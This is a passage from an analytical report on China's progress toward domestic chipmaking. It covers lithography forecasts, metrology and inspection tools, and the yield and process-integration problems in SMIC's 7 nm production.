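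Even a confirmed 100 W light source would not put a Chinese scanner close to production. *104 W EUV Light Source Output Achieved* (2010) reports that a Japanese consortium reached 104 W, then a world record, in May 2010 and planned to ship a source for volume production in 2011. Gigaphoton, the company that announced the result, still supplies no sources for EUV scanners. Wang writes that the company's EUV products are used mainly for inspection and measurement.

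Other Chinese teams are further from a product. Lin Nan, who used to lead light source technology at ASML, heads a Shanghai group that built a source with solid-state lasers instead of carbon dioxide lasers, as Zhang (2025) reported for TMTPost. *Lattice design of a storage-ring-based light source* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a particle accelerator that could produce several hundred watts of EUV, but it has not yet been built. A working accelerator would let China produce EUV light without tin, though it would still need the mirrors.

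Chinese announcements about lithography have a poor record. In CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, Jacob Wentz and Anita Lin explain that local governments, universities and companies exaggerate their progress to win recognition and money from Beijing. They cite an electron-beam machine from Hangzhou that is suitable for research and mask-making but draws patterns too slowly for mass production. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says that China attracted attention a few years ago with a less advanced scanner, but that he has yet to hear of a fab using it for mass production.

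### A forecast from ASML's history

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published its lithography forecast with the publication The Substrate in June 2026. The forecast estimates when Chinese immersion DUV scanners that can make 7 nm chips and Chinese EUV scanners that can make 5 nm chips will enter large-scale commercial use. A machine that only produces light or a few working chips doesn't count.

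The project made each forecast in two ways. Its industry method measures how long the world's industry took to develop a technology, then adds that time to the year China started:

forecast = Chinese start + (commercial use abroad − start abroad).

Its product method finds the year in which ASML had a machine similar to China's best one, then assumes that China will need as long as ASML did from that point:

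forecast = year of the Chinese machine + (commercial use abroad − year of the similar ASML machine).

| Milestone | Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm | Industry | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 |
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm | Product | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm | Industry | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
| EUV for 5 nm | Product | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

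For immersion, the 30 years run from the first DUV research tool in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. The project adds them to 2002, when SMEE was founded. The 27 years run from ASML's first DUV tool in 1991 to the same 2018 milestone, and the project adds them to 2011, its date for SMEE's first comparable tool. The product method treats Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as similar to ASML's machines of 2007. Eight years after 2007, ASML shipped the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, and eleven years after 2007, TSMC used immersion scanners for 7 nm production.

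The 23 years for EUV run from the founding of an American research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. China's start date is either 2015, when a national plan made EUV a goal, or 2021, when Huawei and its partners began serious work. The product method compares the Shenzhen prototype with demonstration tools that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008.

The project takes the midpoint of each range as its central estimate. For immersion, this is about 2035 by either method. For EUV, it is 2041 by the industry method and 2038 by the product method.

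### Did the July news refute the forecast?

A month after the forecast, news came that Aishengna had started manufacturing immersion scanners. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com staff article, presented this as an embarrassment for the analysts. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day.

The news that Aishengna was starting to build a few 28 nm machines doesn't refute the AI Futures Project's forecast, which was about large-scale commercial use at 7 nm. The article's headline also overstates the forecast, which has 2032 as its earliest date and the mid-2030s as its central estimate.

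The news is still a reason to expect the milestone slightly sooner. According to the forecast, Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027, and Aishengna, which absorbed some of Yuliangsheng's staff, started mass production in 2026. ASML shipped the NXT:1950i in 2009, according to the project, and it took six more years to reach the NXT:1980Di and nine to reach 7 nm production at TSMC. If Aishengna's machine is as good as the NXT:1950i, adding these intervals to 2026 gives 2032–2035, one year earlier than the product method's original range. If Aishengna's first machines are worse than that, the method no longer gives an earlier date.

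A bigger problem is that the forecast never gives a number for "large-scale". Huawei's 2026 target for AI processors may require only four to eleven immersion scanners, so 20 Chinese machines that print 7 nm layers accurately might supply much of the country's AI chip production long before its scanner industry is large by ASML's standards, and possibly before the forecast date. But no Chinese scanner has publicly shown the overlay accuracy those machines would need.

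### Can one company's history predict China's?

The ranges look like margins of error, but they mainly reflect uncertainty about which year to count from. Every calculation assumes that China will develop lithography at the speed at which ASML and its partners did. To relax that assumption, let r be China's speed relative to theirs. The product method becomes

forecast = 2025 + (years ASML took) / r.

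| China's speed | Immersion DUV for 7 nm | EUV for 5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Half of ASML's | 2041–2047 | 2049–2053 |
| Same as ASML's | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |
| One and a half times ASML's | 2030–2032 | 2033–2034 |
| Twice ASML's | 2029–2031 | 2031–2032 |

A single past case can't show which row is most likely. A forecast based only on the company that succeeded can estimate how long success takes, but it leaves out the possibility that China never succeeds. Nikon and Canon also tried to develop EUV, and neither brought a machine to market.

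ASML's dates may also make China look slower than it will be. TSMC started 7 nm production in 2018, three years after ASML's first suitable scanner, partly because the industry moves between nodes on a commercial schedule. The gap therefore reflects more than the difficulty of building the scanner. SMIC already has a 7 nm process that runs on ASML's machines, so it could try a good enough Chinese scanner on one layer at a time instead of inventing the whole process first. That could make the gap shorter for China.

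Wang writes that China's etch industry took 20 years to produce tools for the deepest holes in advanced memory chips, and that deposition took at least 15. Counting 20 years from SMEE's founding in 2002 would have wrongly predicted an advanced Chinese scanner in 2022, an error the industry method at least avoids. SMEE had none in commercial use by then, so lithography has taken China longer than etching.

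### What could change the pace

China knows which design works. ASML tried xenon before it settled on tin to generate EUV light, and Chinese engineers can start with tin. They can study decades of published research, immersion scanners that China already owns and, according to the AI Futures Project, trade secrets that Chinese hackers and a former employee took from ASML. This knowledge helps most with choosing a design, and Chinese companies still have to learn how to make components such as the mirrors.

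Recruited engineers bring some of that practical skill. In CSET's 2021 survey of seven industry experts, talent with technical know-how was rated about as important to Chinese toolmaking as investment, blueprints and access to foreign tools combined. The sample is small, but the Shenzhen team's reliance on ASML veterans is consistent with the result. China has offered such recruits signing bonuses starting at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000), according to Reuters.

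State money lets Chinese suppliers develop parts before they have a paying customer. The third phase of the national chip fund has $48 billion to invest across the industry and explicitly targets lithography. ASML's suppliers had to justify the same work commercially, without knowing whether EUV would ever sell. But Wentz and Lin warn that China's way of funding research often duplicates projects and prolongs failing ones.

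AI could help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, with simulations and with planning experiments. ASML had no comparable help in the 2010s. But engineers must still grow mirror coatings, run lasers for months and expose wafers. Suppose a third of a 12-year programme is software and design work, and AI makes this part ten times as fast. The programme then takes 4/10 + 8 = 8.4 years, which moves an EUV forecast from 2037 to 2033. Making the design work infinitely fast would save less than another half-year. To save more, AI would have to reduce the number of physical tests, which the AI Futures Project treats as one of the largest uncertainties in its forecast.

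Weak suppliers are the most obvious cause of delay. ASML could turn to Zeiss and Trumpf, which already led their fields, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of universities and state institutes. Chinese companies have barely started work on photoresist for EUV. A scanner needs all of its main parts, so the slowest one sets the date:

ready = latest of (source, mirrors, stage, photoresist) + time to integrate them.

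If the source were ready in 2031, the stage in 2032 and the mirrors in 2036, a scanner would still have to wait for the mirrors even if the source arrived two years earlier. Langdao's prototype, however good, is therefore weak evidence of when China will have a scanner.

Chinese experts disagree about whether parts or integration is the bigger problem. Leaders from SMIC, Naura and other companies wrote in early 2026 that China had made breakthroughs in EUV lasers, stages and optics but still had to combine them, according to TrendForce's *“China’s ASML” by 2030?* (2026). Reuters' sources blamed the optics. They were describing an actual machine, whereas the executives were arguing for a national programme to integrate parts, so the sources' account is probably the better guide to the prototype. Both could be right if mirrors hold back the first machines and integration later holds back the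 move to mass production.

Fabs can also slow a toolmaker by refusing to use its machines. ASML and TSMC developed EUV production together, and TSMC, Intel and Samsung all invested in ASML. But Chinese fabs have preferred to buy from ASML whenever they could. A Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that domestic lithography was "only theoretically usable", because academics had tested it but no fab had dared to run it. SMIC's tests since 2025 suggest that this reluctance is fading, and tighter controls on ASML would reduce it further. *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) similarly reports that ASML's dominance is safe unless Washington intervenes.

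Even a willing fab may not be a very useful partner. When a wafer is defective, engineers have to work out whether the scanner or another step caused the fault. SMIC has less experience with this than TSMC, and its low yields at advanced nodes leave fewer good wafers to learn from. Export controls on etch, deposition and measuring tools make this even harder.

### How the other forecasts compare

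Most of the apparent disagreement between forecasters comes from their choice of milestone.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, according to Reuters | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully domestic DUV tools and pre-commercial EUV tools | 2030 |
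| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production of immersion DUV | 2028–2031 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale use of immersion DUV at 7 nm | 2032–2038 |
| ASML's chief executive, 2024 | China is 10–15 years behind | 2034–2039 to reach the 2024 level |
| Ahn Jin-ho, April 2026 | EUV for high-volume manufacturing | Unlikely before 2036 |
| UBS, September 2026 | A viable alternative to ASML's EUV | Not before 2036 |
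| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale use of EUV at 5 nm | 2037–2044 |

Ahn told The Star (*China’s EUV goals not likely this decade*, 2026) that China could build a one-off EUV machine. He could therefore accept the 2030 date for working chips and still doubt that mass production will follow by 2036. The headline's "this decade" is a shorter period than the one Ahn discussed, which was the next ten years. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* mixes the same two periods. Readers who take the headlines literally could think these experts have ruled out EUV only until 2030.

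UBS found that Chinese patents on light sources and laser subsystems were about as mature as ASML's were in 2004, 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV tools. Adding 15 years to 2026 gives 2041, well inside the AI Futures Project's range. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both forecasts assume that China will repeat ASML's timetable. Patents are also weak evidence of whether a company can make a reliable machine. In addition, UBS examined the source and laser, but the Shenzhen team's worst problem was the mirrors.

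ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004 and its first one suitable for 7 nm in 2015. If China in 2026 really matches ASML in 2004 and advances at the same pace, it would have a scanner suitable for 7 nm around 2037. UBS's shorter forecast for immersion, two to five years, therefore makes more sense if it refers to 28 nm machines or assumes that China will progress much faster than ASML did. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* reports that UBS expects Chinese chipmakers to start using immersion scanners in production in that period, but does not specify the node.

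ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, knows the technology better than most outside analysts, but he estimates that China is 10–15 years behind, and ASML benefits if investors believe him. They would worry less about Chinese competitors. He also doesn't say what milestone China would reach in that time, so his estimate is hard to prove wrong.

Patel's forecast is the boldest. For EUV, it is compatible with the slower forecasts, since ASML had machines that could count as pre-commercial from 2006 but did not reach commercial production until 2019. For DUV, how ambitious it is depends on what "fully indigenized" means. A 28 nm scanner with only Chinese parts by 2030 would require Aishengna to replace its remaining Japanese components within four years. If Patel means scanners in large-scale use at 7 nm, China would have to do in five years what took ASML eight to eleven.

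## Could Chinese fabs measure and inspect advanced chips without foreign tools?

Even with a Chinese scanner as good as ASML's, fabs would need other machines to check what it had printed. Chinese companies sell several kinds of metrology and inspection tool, but customers are still testing the leading Chinese maker's most sensitive optical model, and the company lists no tool for inspecting masks. Without foreign tools, Chinese fabs could probably keep making advanced chips for a while, but their yields would improve more slowly.

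### What the tools look for

Fabs measure feature width because it affects how fast a transistor switches and how much current it leaks. They measure film thickness because an etch step timed for a 20 nm film leaves residue if the film is 22 nm thick. The scanner uses measurements from overlay tools to correct its alignment on later wafers. Inspection tools look for particles, scratches, broken wires and short circuits.

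Masks need especially strict inspection because a scanner copies any flaw in the mask into each of the about one hundred rectangles it prints on a wafer. A large AI chip fills most of a rectangle, so one serious flaw can spoil every chip.

Most inspection tools are optical. They shine light on the wafer and compare neighbouring chips, which should look the same. A defect much smaller than the wavelength slightly changes the light that comes back, even though it doesn't form a sharp image. Bright-field tools collect the light that the pattern reflects. Dark-field tools collect only scattered light, so a smooth surface looks black and a particle looks bright.

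Electron-beam tools scan the surface with a narrow beam of electrons and produce much sharper images, but slowly. Optical inspection can be over 1,000 times faster, according to the *2025 Annual Report Summary* (2026) of Skyverse, a leading Chinese maker of these tools. The company cites Yole Group's estimate that optical tools made up 77% of world metrology and inspection sales in 2025, electron-beam tools 18% and X-ray tools 3%.

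Suppose an optical tool checks a wafer in six minutes and an electron-beam tool needs 100 hours. In one hour, the electron beam covers 1% of the wafer. If 20 defects of some kind lie scattered at random, the chance that this 1% contains at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

The fab would have to spend 12 hours checking 1% of each of 12 wafers to have a 90% chance of finding one such defect. If each wafer had only one, the fab would have to check 1% of each of about 230 wafers. Fabs therefore use electron beams mainly to measure selected features and to look closely at defects that an optical tool has already found.

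Multipatterning gives a fab more alignments to measure. A layer printed in one exposure has to line up only with the layer beneath. If the fab splits the layer into n exposures, each must line up with the layer beneath and with all the others, which makes n(n + 1)/2 alignments, or three for two exposures and ten for four. Fabs don't measure every pair on every wafer, but Chinese fabs still need more measurement than a fab with EUV does, and export controls make measurement tools harder for them to buy.

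### KLA and its rivals

The world market for metrology and inspection tools passed $18 billion in 2025, about 14% of spending on wafer fab equipment, according to Yole Group. KLA, Applied Materials and Japan's Lasertec lead the market. KLA has the widest range, Lasertec specialises in inspecting masks, and Japan's Hitachi High-Tech is known for electron microscopes that measure the width of features. ASML sells overlay and electron-beam tools as well as scanners. McGuire overlooks Lasertec and Hitachi High-Tech in claiming that the five largest toolmakers have the whole market.

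KLA still expected China to provide 25–28% of its revenue in 2026, according to a summary of its January earnings call by StatementDog (2026), a Taiwanese investment site. At that share, KLA's forecast first-quarter revenue of $3.35 billion would include roughly $840–940 million from China, counting servicing. Skyverse's sales in all of 2025 were 2.05 billion yuan, or about $290 million.

These Chinese sales must come from fabs that make older chips, because American rules bar KLA and Applied Materials from selling to advanced fabs. Japanese and European companies can still sell simpler tools to the advanced fabs, according to McGuire.

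### What Skyverse can make

The table shows world sales for each type of tool and Skyverse's progress in each. The sales figures come from Skyverse's annual report summary. The information on progress comes from that summary, Skyverse's March 2025 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, and an April 2026 note by Huang Ruilian of the Chinese broker Huaxi Securities. The table omits types that together account for less than 6% of sales.

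| Type of tool | Share of world sales, 2024 | Skyverse's position |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-field inspection of very small defects | 19.4% | Customers testing it |
| Mask inspection | 12.6% | None listed |
| Inspection of larger defects in patterns | 10.2% | Volume production |
| Inspection of bare wafers | 10.0% | Volume production |
| Electron-beam inspection and defect review | 9.7% | None listed |
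| Optical measurement of feature width | 9.1% | Market share rising |
| Dark-field inspection of very small defects | 7.3% | Volume sales from 2025 |
| Overlay measurement | 6.3% | Volume production |
| Electron-beam measurement of feature width | 6.1% | Memory makers testing it |
| Film thickness | 3.7% | Volume production |

Skyverse has made fast progress. Customers were still testing its dark-field tool in March 2025, and the company was selling it in volume by the end of the year. Its total sales grew 49% in 2025. But it lost 123 million yuan before one-off gains, after spending 656 million yuan (about $92 million), almost a third of its revenue, on research. KLA expected to spend $645 million on research, sales and administration in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

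Skyverse does not publish the nodes its tools can handle. When the exchange asked about its development plans and technical difficulties, the company applied to keep the details for each tool confidential. It acknowledged a gap with foreign competitors, noting that KLA introduced bare-wafer inspection tools for 7 nm in 2018 and for 5 nm and below in 2020.

Skyverse's published descriptions of sensitivity are also vague. The company says its dark-field tool is suitable for nanometre-scale defects and its general tool for patterned wafers for defects just under a micrometre (1,000 nm). A useful specification would give the smallest defect the tool reliably finds, the kind of pattern and the scan speed, since tools are usually more sensitive when they scan more slowly.

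Other Chinese companies are entering the market. SiCarrier showed about 30 products in March 2025, including metrology tools, according to Tom's Hardware, which doesn't give the metrology tools' process nodes or sensitivity. China Daily reported in August 2026 that AMEC's range now includes metrology too. These launches are only weak evidence that fabs trust the tools in production.

### How much does a 25% share mean?

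The Chinese industry association puts the 2025 localization rate for metrology and inspection at 25%, but Bernstein and Huang both put it at 10%. Sales by Skyverse, which describes itself as a domestic leader, support the lower figure. Skyverse cites a Yole estimate of $4.45 billion for the Chinese market in 2025, which gives the company a market share of about 6%. For the localization rate to reach 25%, other Chinese companies would have had to sell nearly three times as much as Skyverse.

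As with the overall localization rate, counting machines instead of spending could explain much of the difference. Skyverse built 197 tools in 2023 and had revenue of 891 million yuan, or roughly $640,000 per tool, far less than most chipmaking machines cost. A fab could therefore buy many Skyverse tools while spending most of its measurement budget at KLA.

Even if the 25% figure is accurate, it would not show that China could inspect advanced chips. The six tool types that Skyverse already made in volume in 2024 account for about 31% of world sales. If Chinese fabs buy tool types in the same proportions, Chinese companies could reach 25% by supplying four fifths of the fabs' purchases of those six types, without selling any bright-field or mask inspection tools. Many of the sales could also be for older nodes or packaging lines, which Skyverse supplies. CSET warns for similar reasons that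 market share is a poor measure of particular capabilities.

China is further behind in metrology and inspection than in etching or deposition. A 10% share of the Chinese market for these tools is worth about $445 million, or a little over 2% of the world market. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) puts China's 2025 world share at 10.2% in etching and cleaning, 9.8% in deposition and 0.2% in lithography. Deutsche Bank expected Chinese toolmakers to win 25–30% of their home market in 2026, or close to 40% excluding lithography and metrology, according to Zhang Yaqi (2026) of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

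### Better parts or better software?

An optical inspection tool needs a bright, steady light source, lenses with very little distortion, sensitive detectors and a stage that moves the wafer smoothly. Electron-beam tools replace the light source and glass lenses with an electron source and magnetic or electric lenses. Noise from a poor detector or vibration in the stage can hide the faint signal of a small defect.

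Skyverse told the exchange that it had lined up domestic suppliers for the core parts of its main products and that its supply was basically secure. It had reason to sound confident because it was seeking approval to raise 2.5 billion yuan from investors. Its main products at the time did not include the bright-field tool, and the domestic parts may not perform as well as foreign ones.

KLA's experience is better evidence that these parts can be scarce. It had already sold most of its output for the first half of 2026, and said long waits for optics and other components were limiting supply. KLA is an American company with access to the world's best suppliers, so a Chinese competitor would probably find similar optics at least as hard to get, even without government restrictions.

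Even with good parts, inspection tools would need software that can separate real defects from harmless variation. More than half of Skyverse's 493 researchers in September 2024 worked on software and algorithms, compared with about a fifth on optics. Suppose a wafer has 50 real defects and 5,000 harmless variations. A program that flags 90% of the defects and 2% of the variations gives engineers 145 alarms to check, 45 of them real. With the same optics, a program that finds the same defects but flags 20% of the variations would give them 1,045 alarms to check.

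To improve such a program, a toolmaker needs wafers with real defects from a fab's own process. Skyverse says it has to test its tools repeatedly on customers' sample wafers, but fabs tightly control where the wafers go because they contain trade secrets. The restrictions are strictest for the most advanced wafers. Skyverse gave this as one reason for expanding in Shanghai, close to its customers.

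Subcomponents are therefore only part of the problem in metrology. If Skyverse could buy any foreign light source, detector or stage, it could probably build a more sensitive machine, but it would still need to work with advanced fabs for years to make the results useful. China has few such fabs, and they have good reason to keep using their KLA tools as long as those last.

### Slower learning, with an exception

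A fab with poor inspection can still run wafers through its other machines, but it finds many defects only when it tests finished chips, so it corrects them more slowly. Suppose a fab has to make ten improvements one after another, and each takes three weeks once engineers know about the problem. If inspection during production reveals each problem within a week, the ten improvements take at most 40 weeks. If the fab has to wait 12 weeks for final testing each time, they take 150 weeks.

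| Problems visible during production | Average time per improvement | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 weeks | 40 weeks |
| Half | 9.5 weeks | 95 weeks |
| None | 15 weeks | 150 weeks |

If yield rises steadily from 20% to 40% over these periods, a fab that detects half its problems makes about 16% fewer working chips in the first 95 weeks than a fab that detects all of them. That is a serious loss, but production continues. Real fabs work on several problems at once, which shortens all three periods.

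The argument that poor measurement only slows learning is weaker for overlay, because multipatterning at 7 nm would probably fail outright without overlay measurements. Skyverse already sells overlay tools in volume, and a third-generation model added to its sales in 2025. If that model is accurate enough for 7 nm, China has a substitute for foreign tools in one of the measurements it needs most.

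SMIC South has China's largest 7 nm production line. McGuire says it has expanded and improved its yields with the help of tools and servicing from US allies, which suggests that an advanced fab can keep improving without new American tools. But the fab may also still be using American inspection tools that it bought earlier, so its progress doesn't show that Chinese tools could replace them.

Memory makers' tests provide more direct evidence about Chinese tools. Huang reports that Skyverse's X-ray tool for measuring deep, narrow holes has passed a memory customer's tests, and that leading memory makers are testing Skyverse's electron-beam tool for measuring feature width. Passing means that the X-ray tool can do one difficult job on a real process. A fab also needs bright-field inspection to find unexpected defects, and Skyverse's bright-field tool was still in trials in April 2026.

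A shortage would affect new production lines before existing ones, because existing lines already have their KLA tools and new lines would need more. Chinese companies might move some tools from older lines, as they have done with scanners. For full independence, they would need domestic replacements for all the foreign tools, including the mask inspection tools that Skyverse doesn't list.

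## How much of the shortfall is know-how and yield rather than equipment?

A fab with good scanners and inspection tools can still throw away most of its chips. Press reports from 2025 put yields for SMIC's large AI processors at 20–40%. Raising yield from 40% to 60%, Huawei's target, would increase output by half without any new machines. But even a perfect yield would multiply output by only two and a half to five, and American companies produce 50 to 100 times as much as China. Low yield can therefore explain only a modest part of the gap, and some of it is due to SMIC's machines rather than its inexperience.

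### A fault that starts several steps earlier

Process integration is the work of making hundreds of manufacturing steps together produce working chips. Quadruple patterning is a good example of why this is hard. As in double patterning, the fab coats printed lines and keeps only the thin walls of coating on their sides. It then does the same to those walls, which leaves four walls for every line the scanner printed.

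Working for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open and measured a phone processor made on SMIC's newest process. They concluded in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* that SMIC makes its transistor fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current, by printing lines 128 nm apart and turning them into a grid with a spacing of about 32 nm.

In a simplified version of this process, the printed lines are 48 nm wide and each coating is 16 nm thick. The final walls and the gaps between them are then all 16 nm wide, and the gaps repeat in groups of four.

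| Fault | Widths of four neighbouring gaps |
|---|---|
| None | 16, 16, 16, 16 nm |
| Printed lines 2 nm too wide | 16, 18, 16, 14 nm |
| First coating 1 nm too thick | 17, 16, 17, 14 nm |
| Second coating 1 nm too thick | 16, 14, 16, 14 nm |

All three faults produce a 14 nm gap, so an engineer who measures only the narrowest gap can't tell which step to correct. The fault may not be noticed until much later. If the fab is making wires, it etches a trench through each gap and fills it with copper, and a trench that is too narrow may leave a hole in the metal. The hole forms even though the copper tool is working perfectly, because of a coating that another tool applied weeks before.

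The best place to correct an error may be a different step from the one that caused it. If the first coating is 1 nm too thick, the fab can print its lines 1 nm narrower, and the gaps become 17, 15, 17 and 15 nm. The right scanner setting therefore depends on a machine used later in the process.

SMIC's chips show signs of these effects. Ahmad and Wagner found that the finest wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, which they attribute to quadruple patterning. The trenches for those wires also taper more than trenches in layers that need only double patterning. Some taper is deliberate, because it helps the copper fill the trench.

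A written recipe can record every temperature, gas flow and exposure time, but rarely records which settings depend on each other. A process with 1,000 steps has almost 500,000 pairs of steps. Most of these pairs don't matter, and engineers usually learn which ones do by tracing a failure. The settings also have to suit one fab's particular machines, which wear and drift. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions earlier reports that SMIC copied TSMC's first 7 nm process. Even with a perfect copy, SMIC would have had to work out many of the settings again for its own tools.

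### Why large chips suffer most

The simplest yield formula assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random and that any defect ruins a chip:

yield = exp(−A × D),

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of serious defects per square centimetre. A 6.6 cm² AI chip at 0.2 defects per cm² has 1.32 defects on average, and exp(−1.32), or 27%, of the chips have none.

| Chip | Area | Yield at 0.2 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² |
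|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 1.2 cm² | 79% | 89% |
| Smaller AI chip | 4.0 cm² | 45% | 67% |
| Large AI chip | 6.6 cm² | 27% | 52% |

Halving the defect density adds an eighth to the output of phone chips but nearly doubles the output of large AI chips. A fab can therefore have good yields on phone processors while its yields on AI chips are still poor. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), SMIC had devoted little of its capacity to Huawei's Ascend AI processors because, given this difference, smaller phone chips made more business sense.

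Huawei has shrunk the dies, or pieces of silicon, in its processors, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, thinks yield is the likely reason. The Ascend 910C of 2025 joined two dies of about 6.65 cm² each, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 joins two of about 4 cm². A 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones. At 0.2 defects per cm², about 21 of the larger dies would work, compared with 64 of the smaller ones, so the fab would get almost twice as much working silicon area from each wafer.

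The method depends on testing the dies before joining them. If Huawei joined untested 4 cm² dies in pairs, both would work in only 20% of the packages. Joining more dies also makes packaging harder, and a failed package wastes the working dies in it.

The formula is limited because real defects tend to cluster, for instance along a scratch, which leaves more of the other chips untouched. A common correction, yield = (1 + AD/2)⁻², raises the large chip's estimated yield at 0.2 defects per cm² from 27% to 36% but hardly changes the phone chip's. The defect density also depends on the process, because a particle that is harmless on a 28 nm chip can break a wire on a 7 nm one.

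Some chips without defects still fail because they run too slowly or need too much voltage. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) mentioned rumours that many of China's advanced chips, especially large ones, had this problem. These failures come from small variations across the whole wafer, such as the uneven wires in SMIC's phone processor, and removing particles doesn't fix them.

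Manufacturers can also sell partly faulty chips. Suppose that 32 identical cores take up 80% of a 6.6 cm² chip, and the company sells any chip with at least 30 working cores, as long as the other 20% of the area has no defects. At 0.2 defects per cm², the share of chips it can sell rises from 27% to about 70%, though some of them perform up to 6% worse. This method suits AI processors well because they consist mostly of repeated units.

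Published yields are hard to interpret because reports almost never specify whether they include salvaged chips, which have one or two dead cores. A 40% yield on this chip means about 0.14 defects per cm² if only perfect chips count, but about 0.4 if salvaged chips count too.

### SMIC's three versions of 7 nm

SMIC has introduced three generations of its 7 nm process without EUV. It was shipping chips from the first, N+1, by 2022, and the second, N+2, appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023. The third, N+3, makes the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that chip well short of the density of TSMC's and Samsung's commercial 5 nm processes, though some observers had expected it to reach the 5 nm node.

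Ahmad and Wagner compared the SMIC-made Kirin 9030 with a cheaper phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a refined 7 nm process that uses some EUV. By their measure, SMIC fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre and TSMC 108 million. SMIC achieved this with tighter wiring, quadruple patterning where TSMC needs only double, and a more compact arrangement of the contacts on each transistor. TSMC reached nearly the same density without these measures, each of which leaves less room for error in manufacturing.

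The Kirin chip also uses a lot of power. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Apple has a newer TSMC process and more advanced core designs, so the comparison is a poor measure of SMIC's skill alone. The Kirin's smaller cores couldn't hold their rated top speeds, which may be due to heat, unstable power or the manufacturing process.

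The Kirin 9030 is small, at about 1.4 cm², so its success is weak evidence of how large AI chips would fare. TechInsights expects low yields on those chips and judged in March 2026 that N+3 would not be viable for them. It attributed this to the newness of the process as well as the limits of DUV.

Huawei seems to be trying anyway. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950 uses N+3, and one version was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. This is easier to reconcile with TechInsights' account if TechInsights had dies of the older 6.65 cm² size in mind. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* suggests that Chinese companies could get reasonable yields and large volumes by using smaller dies with advanced packaging, which is roughly the approach Huawei has taken. Huawei may also accept losses that a commercial chipmaker would not.

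### What the published yields are worth

Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yields, so the available figures come from leaks and outside estimates. The best known is from the *Financial Times*, which reported in February 2025 that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips to nearly 40%, from 20% about a year earlier. The report, quoted by Wccftech, relied on two people with knowledge of the matter. Tsai writes in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* that the improvement made the Ascend line profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for a yield of 60%.

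In late 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that four in five of the chips SMIC was making for Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, missed their targets, though Cambricon might be able to sell some of them as lesser products. Yield estimates for SMIC's supposed 5 nm process range from 20% to 70%. The higher figure comes from an online tipster, and Sohail notes in *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range* that others disputed it.

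| Date of report | Chip or process | Yield | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Huawei Ascend, 7 nm | Nearly 40%, up from 20% | Two unnamed people, via Wccftech |
| July 2025 | SMIC 5 nm | 60–70% | Online tipster, via Sohail |
| Late 2025 | Cambricon AI chips | About 20% | News report, Tom's Hardware |
| March 2026 | Large AI chips on N+3 | Low, without a figure | Judgement based on a teardown, TechInsights |
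| April 2026 | SMIC 5 nm | As low as 20% | Earlier estimates, via the American Enterprise Institute |

The tipster's figure deserves the least weight. Five months after it appeared, TechInsights found that the chip in Huawei's flagship phone was made with an extended 7 nm process. If SMIC had already been getting yields of 60–70% at 5 nm, Huawei would have had a strong reason to use 5 nm for that chip.

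The Huawei figure has a weakness too. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, which made them before it discovered that Huawei was the real customer. Patel and Kourabi's team estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies. If the 40% includes any of these, or if the 20% refers to an earlier chip, the doubling overstates SMIC's progress.

Comparing yields without knowing chip sizes can also mislead. Tom's Hardware contrasts Cambricon's 20% yield with yields of over 60% in test runs of TSMC's 2 nm process. But if TSMC's test chip measured 1 cm², a 60% yield would mean about 0.5 defects per cm², roughly twice the density that gives a 20% yield on a 6.6 cm² chip.

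But die size can't fully explain the gap between Huawei's and Cambricon's yields. Huawei's 40% yield on a 6.65 cm² die implies 0.14 defects per cm². At that density, even a chip of 8.5 cm², about the largest a scanner can print, would yield 31%, compared with the 20% reported for Cambricon. If both reports are right, the remaining gap could come from stricter tests at Cambricon, more salvage at Huawei or a Huawei design that suits SMIC's process better. The last explanation is plausible because Huawei has worked closely with SMIC for years, and fitting a design to the process is a form of know-how that better scanners would not supply.

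### Learning from each wafer

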